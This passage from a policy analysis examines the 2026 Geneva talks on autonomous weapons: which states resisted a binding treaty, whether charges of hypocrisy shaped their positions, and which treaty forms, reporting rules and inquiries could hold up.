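- By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized "negotiations" of any kind, which some delegates suspected was a bargaining tactic. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, says the night's talks ended just before 5 a.m. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the pro-treaty governments gave way in the last hours because they were afraid of going home with nothing, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

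The meetings were closed, and most of what outsiders know about that night comes from people who wanted a treaty. Løvold, for example, writes for Lex International, an advocacy group. The reliance on such sources matters most for claims about who insisted on which word. The start and end points are public and agree with Løvold's account.

Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. This is mostly right, because either can still veto a binding protocol in 2028. But the United States had asked for five years and voluntary guidelines, and it accepted two years and a mandate that still allows a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

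### Open refusers

At a preparatory meeting in September, a week after the expert group finished, 26 governments commented on its report. Twelve explicitly asked for negotiations: Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Panama, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. None of the twelve is a leading developer of military AI. The other fourteen included the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India, Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and France, though France said a negotiating mandate was possible.

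The governments that did most to prevent a treaty had been open about their position. In the transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big advantages. He wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussions, which is roughly what Russia then fought for. He also promised to work constructively, and Russia broke that promise when it blocked the agenda two months later. But that promise concerned diplomatic conduct, and on autonomous weapons themselves Russia did what it had said it would do.

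Türkiye was just as direct. On the last day of the expert group, its delegate joined the consensus but repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. She also stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment did not require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase. Türkiye sells armed drones to many countries, so it might be expected to take this position, and it would be hard to call the position hypocritical.

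According to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico, Britain, South Korea and Japan also resisted binding rules in November. All three profess more commitment to responsible military AI than Russia does. South Korea helped to found the REAIM summits, and Britain promises not to develop fully autonomous weapons. But neither had promised to support a treaty, and in September both asked only for further work within the CCW. Critics could fairly say that such governments want credit for responsibility without accepting an obligation, which is norm signalling in Sweijs and Romansky's sense but does not break a promise.

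The American position is more complicated. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reports that on the third day of the conference the United States was openly opposing binding rules and backing voluntary guidelines. In September, however, the American delegate praised the passages on "control and human judgment" as critical advances and said they were necessary for obeying the law of war. Existing American policy requires judgment but does not use the word "control". If the rewritten directive on autonomous weapons requires less than the September text, critics will be able to quote the delegate against it.

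That gives critics the kind of leverage the norm-building view predicts. But the same text no longer refers to predictability, reliability or traceability, an omission that Brazil, Norway, Ireland, Mexico and Cuba all regretted in September. A critic could therefore use the text to ask whether an officer exercised judgment over a strike, but not to demand that the weapon's behaviour be traceable afterwards.

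### China and Ukraine

China's public claim to support a ban is the one that most needs checking against its diplomacy. In a statement of only a few sentences in September, China welcomed the expert group's report, supported developing rules "within the Convention" and hoped that the conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate". Its delegate mentioned neither a ban nor a binding treaty, although a dozen other governments asked for negotiations in the same session. China had also abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

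China's conduct in the talks fits the charge that it gives up nothing by supporting a ban. But it did not lead the opposition either. It was not among the five governments that voted against negotiations in October 2026, and the diplomats who described the resistance in Geneva did not name it. A government that expected to lose a technological race might behave this way, since it would lose nothing by letting others argue about limits that would hold back the leader. So might one that wanted to leave the blame to the United States and Russia.

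Ukraine is the government most exposed to the problem a treaty would create. It did not speak at the September session. It abstained in the General Assembly in 2024 on a step towards a treaty, but it signed the voluntary text at A Coruña in 2026. One would expect this from a government whose army depends on drones with growing autonomy and which needs the goodwill of European governments that favour rules. This record also fits earlier statements by Ukrainian officials that they expected such weapons. Nothing here suggests that Ukraine held back because it thought the sponsors were hypocrites.

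### Looking for the charge itself

None of the 26 governments at the September session accused another of hypocrisy or of applying rules selectively, which suggests that accusations of double standards were not driving the talks. The Philippines came closest when it said that great military powers should not dominate the discussion. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had forced fundamental changes on the text at the last minute, but its objection was to their negotiating tactics.

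Delegates at the session were congratulating one another on a report they had just adopted, so the lack of accusations there is weak evidence. Only a few accusations are known from other settings.

| Accuser | Accused | Complaint | What the accuser did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (2018, 2023) | Technologically advanced states | Seeking hegemony through AI | Signed at The Hague; later abstained at the UN and did not sign at Seoul or A Coruña |
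| United States (June 2026) | Competitors | Using AI with little human oversight | Opposed binding rules |
| Russia (November 2026) | European Union | Politicising the talks | Blocked the agenda |

None of these is a clear-cut charge of hypocrisy. China suspected other states' motives, the United States criticised their conduct, and Russia objected to criticism of itself. The American complaint, in Trump's June memorandum, could itself be accused of a double standard. Two of the three accusers later obstructed limits, but both already opposed binding rules, so their accusations seem more likely to have accompanied their decisions than to have caused them.

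The UNIDIR consultations are a better place to look for resentment, since delegates from five regions discussed why they had or had not endorsed the REAIM texts. Afina, who attended all five consultations, lists the main concerns as unequal technical capacity, mistrust, armed groups acquiring AI, nuclear escalation and compliance with international law. The list does not include charges of double standards. Participants were troubled by who had the expertise, data and infrastructure, which is closer to a complaint about inequality than about insincerity.

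This evidence has limits. South Korea and Spain, which hosted summits, funded the study, and participants may have been reluctant to accuse their hosts. Because the report summarises views by theme, it also cannot show whether a particular government accused another and then stayed away. The mistrust that Afina describes could include doubts about sincerity that nobody wanted to state openly.

Campaigners are less restrained, but their criticism is often about governments' interests. Human Rights Watch noted in 2024 that many of the governments that opposed or abstained on the resolution were investing heavily in military AI. This is an accusation of self-interest that a proponent of the security view would agree with.

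### Battlefield value and the consensus rule

The military value of autonomous weapons explains much of how states divided in Geneva. The proposal's sponsors were mostly governments that do not expect to fight with these weapons soon, and its strongest opponents were building or selling them. In September, Singapore's delegate openly argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. India asked others to remember that governments face "different security realities" and warned against stigmatising new technology.

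Threats and capabilities narrow down what a government is likely to do, but they do not determine it. Pakistan has an army and a large, hostile neighbour, yet it has long asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. On the second day of the conference it said that the convention's credibility depended on the decision. A defender of the security view can answer that a ban would hold India back more than Pakistan. That may be true, but then the same theory explains both support for a treaty and opposition to one, and it is hard to say what would count against it. NATO members also took different positions. Belgium co-sponsored the fast timetable, while Germany wanted an "international instrument" but did not insist that it be binding.

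The consensus rule explains why a large majority got so little. On 29 October, 163 governments voted for negotiations and 5 voted against. Three weeks later, all of those five except North Korea were parties to the CCW conference, where any one of the 128 parties could block a decision. The conference dropped the word "negotiate". Had the CCW decided by majority vote, Schialer's mandate would almost certainly have passed. But the rule does not explain why Russia objected, and a majority vote could not have made Russia or the United States accept the resulting protocol.

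The consensus rule in Geneva may also make it harder to see whether governments use hypocrisy as a pretext. A government that can block a proposal by saying no has little need to justify itself by pointing to others' hypocrisy. In the General Assembly, where no single government can block a resolution, one that votes with few others has more reason to justify its vote. Researchers looking for pretexts would therefore learn more from the explanations of vote in New York than from the Geneva transcripts.

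None of the seven governments that sponsored the November proposal has a notorious gap between its promises and its use of military AI. Russia blocked the proposal anyway, on the grounds that existing law is enough and the weapons are useful. American conduct could still have mattered at the margins, for example if it made British or Japanese diplomats less willing to press for a treaty that their ally rejected, but that would be an effect of American refusal more than of American hypocrisy.

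### What nobody has measured

No study seems to have measured whether a charge of hypocrisy has changed any government's vote, signature or negotiating position on military AI. The existing experiments concern refugees, elections, invasions and repression, and the records of the AI talks allow only the rough comparisons here.

Researchers could go through the UN's transcripts since 2014, record who accused whom of hypocrisy, and check whether the speaker or its listeners later shifted their positions. But few governments have changed position. Only about a dozen voted differently in 2024 than in 2023, and most of the new abstainers had Russia as a neighbour or an enemy, so it would be hard to tell whether a grievance or a security threat had changed their votes.

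An experiment could test whether a sponsor's perceived hypocrisy makes officials less willing to support limits on military AI. Morse and Pratt have shown that some officials will answer a survey. Researchers could describe the same draft protocol on autonomous weapons to two groups of defence and foreign ministry staff, tell only one group that the sponsor had broken its own rules on human approval, and ask both groups whether their government should join. If the researchers also varied how well inspectors could check compliance, they would learn whether a sponsor's record still matters when officials do not have to rely on its word.

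## Which kinds of agreement can withstand the charge

Negotiators will have to choose a form of agreement before anyone runs such an experiment. In November 2026 they gave themselves until 2028 to draw up an instrument in Geneva on autonomous weapons, and campaigners who wanted more are already looking at other routes. The form affects who can make a charge of hypocrisy, what evidence they could produce, and what would follow if the charge were true.

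| Form | Who can accuse whom | What others can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code, such as the Political Declaration | Anyone can accuse an endorser | Published policies | Bad publicity |
| CCW protocol agreed by consensus | Parties can accuse one another, including any great powers that join | Mostly states' own reports | Consultations; the accused can block a joint finding |
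| Treaty among willing states | Members can accuse one another; outsiders can accuse members that help non-members | States' own reports and campaigners' monitoring | A majority can condemn the breach |
| Narrow deal between rivals | Mainly each rival the other | Whatever their intelligence services see | The other side may stop keeping the deal |

### How exposed each form is

A voluntary code attracts the most accusations of hypocrisy, but each one does little damage. Its wording is usually too vague for anyone to prove a breach, and no state gave up a weapon in reliance on it, so an accusation gives no state reason to take one back up. Clearer wording may lead fewer states to sign, as it apparently did at A Coruña.

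A CCW protocol would be law, and it could include the United States, Russia and China. Since any of them could block the text, it would probably contain only promises that all three were ready to make. Løvold reports that under one November draft, the future instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". An army that broke such a protocol would usually be breaking the law of war already, so the charge of hypocrisy would add little to the charge of a war crime.

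The CCW is ill-equipped to handle alleged violations once an agreement is in place. It has no inspectors, and if its parties went on deciding by consensus, an accused government could veto any finding against it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, outvoted Iran in 2011 and Syria in 2021. The CCW is also functioning poorly. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 shrank to half an hour of administrative decisions after they struggled to find a country willing to chair it.

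If willing states wrote a separate treaty, as they did for landmines, its first members would be fairly sincere. Russia and the United States would not be hypocritical to use the banned weapons if they had never promised not to. The charge would fall on members whose allies had not joined. Suppose Belgium joined a ban on autonomous attacks against people and then helped pay for Ukrainian drones that make them. Critics would accuse it of a double standard, and if the treaty forbade assistance, Belgium would also be breaking its word. Drafters would have to decide whether members may fund, train or fight beside armies that use the weapons.

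The more serious objection is that states that expect to use autonomous weapons would stay out of such a treaty, so it might bind only those that least need binding. Wan and colleagues accept that the largest military powers would not join at first, but argue that standards tend to spread once they exist. The American record on landmines partly supports this argument, though the United States may find autonomous drones harder to do without than landmines.

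The best example of a narrow deal between rivals dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. They affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two governments had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). China's official summary included a similar affirmation, Dawn reported.

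The same readout contains a much vaguer promise, to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which has the same weakness as a voluntary code. The nuclear promise is harder to attack because whether a person decided to launch is a definite fact, and neither leader has any obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war.

But the promise covers only the decision, not the software that shapes it. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American strategy for a command network that uses AI to analyse incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. The Pentagon also plans to integrate nuclear command and communications into the network. If a president launched because such a network wrongly reported an attack, a human would still have made the decision. Neither China nor the United States could inspect the other's network to find out how much the software had contributed.

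A breach has no formal consequences either, and Biden left office two months after the meeting with no text binding his successor. States without nuclear weapons might add that both governments had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate these weapons away, and were now promising only to be careful with them. This deal is still probably the least vulnerable of the four to a charge of hypocrisy, because both sides want to keep it whatever they think of each other, but it is also the least demanding.

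### Modest promises

Biden and Xi promised something that both governments were almost certainly doing already. Armies could do the same with autonomous weapons. An army whose drone pilots mark each target before the software takes over could promise to keep doing so, instead of promising "meaningful human control" and arguing later about what it meant. For a decision-support system, an army could first measure how long its officers spend on each proposed target. If the average is four minutes (an invented figure), it could promise that nobody will approve a target in less than two minutes.

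Two minutes would then be an official standard, and an army that used to take ten might see no reason to continue. Modest promises can legitimize current practice, and the ICRC had a similar worry about the expert group's draft in August 2026. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepts the draft as a basis for negotiations but asks that it not "merely restate" the law of war.

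The ICRC proposed two additions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or that use a target profile representing people. The ICRC's lawyers could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The other would limit autonomous attacks to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can change use within hours, so a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon.

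These rules are much clearer than the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from the previous December. They might also be easier to check. Specialists who captured a drone and could read its software might find a profile for human figures, but they couldn't tell from the drone how carefully an officer had thought. But governments are more likely to get caught breaking clear rules, and both armies in Ukraine want drones that can hit soldiers.

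A government could start with a promise it already keeps and set a date for adopting a stricter one. This works only if it is willing to tighten the promise when the date comes, and the nuclear powers' record on disarmament is not encouraging.

### Open exceptions and equal rules

In September, Türkiye's delegate stated exceptions about as broad as open exceptions can be. She said, according to the transcript published by the United Nations, that wherever the text used "must", the word applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. She added that a weapon could act autonomously within limits that a person had authorised beforehand, and that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data. She asked for her statement to appear on the convention's website. Exceptions this broad and public will make it hard for critics to call Türkiye hypocritical,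 but also hard to tell what it agreed to.

An exception is more useful when it is narrow enough to leave the rule intact. The December draft let states keep autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully, in the smallest necessary number, for training and for developing countermeasures. Some participants called this a loophole, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The chair said he had borrowed the idea from the cluster munitions treaty, and others replied that the treaty bans a defined set of weapons. Their objection is a good one, because a government can count and report the bomblets it keeps, but it cannot meaningfully report how many unlawful weapons it owns if it decides for itself which ones are unlawful.

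For decision-support systems, the most honest exception would cover decisions that must be made in seconds. A military could admit that crews defending a ship against missiles have so little time that their approval is little more than a formality, and promise real checks everywhere else. It could publish this category but not the exact conditions in which crews switch to automatic fire, because an attacker would exploit them. The risk is that the category would grow, since officers could also describe many urgent strikes on land as a matter of seconds. Each new exception would be declared as openly as the last.

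Applying one rule to all members removes the complaint that India made about the nuclear treaty. This is harder than it looks for autonomous weapons, because a rule can have the same wording for every state and still let each set its own standard, as Russia wants for human control. Austria warned in September against "a myriad of national approaches", according to the United Nations transcript. Negotiators could instead set identical limits, such as a maximum time that any weapon may search for targets without new human approval. But an hour may be far too long for a drone over a city and too short for a weapon searching for submarines in the open ocean. Negotiators would therefore need different limits for different settings, and every government would lobby for generous limits on its own weapons.

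Equal rules on targeting software would affect members unequally for a different reason. If every member had to ensure that its officers understood why the software had proposed a target, a country that writes its own software could try to comply, but one that buys it abroad would depend on a supplier that may refuse to disclose the training data. Türkiye's statement suggests that exporters would insist on the right to refuse.

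### Deadlines and public reports

The chemical weapons treaty survived a missed deadline because the late states published completion dates and let inspectors watch them destroy their stocks. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also use published completion dates. The December draft asked states to ensure that operators can deactivate a weapon in time or that it disables itself. Members might agree to fit all their existing drones with such a mechanism by a set date, such as 2032, and to report progress every year. They could report percentages to keep the size of their stocks secret.

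This would work less well than it did for chemical weapons, which their owners wanted to get rid of. Without inspectors, other members would have to rely on each government's own report of the percentage. Wan and colleagues compare this kind of self-reporting to pupils checking their own homework, and found that governments concluded 17 new treaties with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Rivals could also easily bring up a missed deadline, as Russia did when the United States was late.

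For decision-support systems, the deadline could apply to record-keeping. By a fixed date, every targeting system would have to log who approved each proposal, when, and what information the officer saw. An army would not show these logs to foreign inspectors, but it could show them to its own country's auditors. American auditors already review related systems. Fujimoto and Benz mention that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon find a way to measure progress on its new command network. The auditors could publish summary figures, such as the share of proposals that officers rejected.

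Few authoritarian governments have auditors whom foreigners would believe, so a reporting rule would produce embarrassing figures mainly about democracies. Democracies might still accept the rule if the figures helped them answer worse accusations.

### Inquiries and legal reviews

On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that attributed the strike to a targeting failure. The Pentagon's AI platform, the Maven Smart System, had processed old data that still listed the site as a military compound, although it had been a school for over a decade.

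The December draft would have required states to investigate possible violations of the law of war involving autonomous weapons. That duty would probably not have covered Minab, because people order the strikes on the targets Maven proposes. SIPRI (2025) warned that governments may be missing a chance to align their talks on autonomous weapons with the wider talks on military AI, and Minab falls between the two sets of talks.

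An inquiry into a strike like Minab would need to find out how old the data was, whether the software displayed the data's age, and whether anyone looked at a recent picture of the building. The army could publish those facts about one strike without revealing much about its methods. It could then make a specific promise, for example that no officer will approve an attack on a building without images from the past month, and later inquiries could check whether officers had kept the promise.

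The main objection is that governments would be investigating themselves. Under the draft, each would also decide whether an incident "may involve" a violation and so needs an inquiry. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission is an outside body, but it needs the consent of the governments concerned and has had very little work. An honest inquiry also does political damage because it gives critics the proof they lacked, and Chow and Levin's results suggest that a minister could not count on being rewarded for candour.

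Governments can also have lawyers review whether soldiers could use a new weapon lawfully before anyone uses it. Stop Killer Robots points out that Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires these legal reviews, and wants a treaty on autonomous weapons to make all such safeguards binding. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The December draft only recommended reviews. By September the paragraph on them apparently used "must", which is why Türkiye put on record that it would review weapons according to its own obligations.

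Neither version required anyone to publish a review. The December draft encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and companies' commercial secrets. A published summary could be useful if it listed the kinds of target and terrain used in testing and the places where commanders may not use the weapon. Critics could then tell, without seeing any code, that something was wrong if a drone that had passed tests only in open country appeared over a town. The army would have to leave out the error rates and their causes, because an enemy could learn from them how to fool the weapon.

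Lawyers may write a blander review if they know outsiders will read it, and a government is unlikely to publish a review that finds its own weapon unlawful. Software also changes, but the December draft called for a new review only after modifications with a "significant" effect on targeting, a qualifier that Stop Killer Robots wanted removed. A government that does not regard its targeting software as a weapon may not review it at all, though it could choose to.

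### Routes to 2028

Governments that want binding rules can prepare an alternative while working within the Geneva process. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots suggested using Article 8 of the CCW if consensus failed. Any party can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views. If a majority (now 65 parties) agree, the Secretary-General convenes a conference open to every state, including those outside the CCW. Russia could not stop such a conference from opening, but it would presumably demand that the conference decide by consensus.

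Wan and colleagues would rather copy the Oslo process on cluster munitions. Governments would commit to a goal before talks began, set a two-year deadline, allow votes, and include campaigners alongside diplomats. The advance commitment should reduce hypocrisy, because a government that does not want a treaty would have to say so at the start or join and be outvoted. If the talks began in early 2027 and met the deadline, they would finish at about the same time as the CCW talks, and both could start from the elements everyone accepted in September.

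Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive, and Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work. They have a point, since a second process would divide the attention of small delegations and give the United States and Russia an excuse to do even less in Geneva. But Belgium had warned in October, as Løvold reported, that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, and the conference then failed to adopt one.

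Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* attributes part of the deadlock to the assumption that governments must either negotiate a binding treaty or do nothing. That criticism is fair, because a government could start publishing legal reviews and strike inquiries next year without any other country's agreement. But a new minister can cancel such a policy as easily as Hegseth replaced Biden's landmine policy. A treaty would at least make the reversal slower and more public.

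The Article 8 route would also test how sincere the treaty's supporters are. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 CCW parties in favour of negotiations, five more than are needed to convene a conference. Some of them might still hesitate to formally support a request that Russia and the United States could not block.
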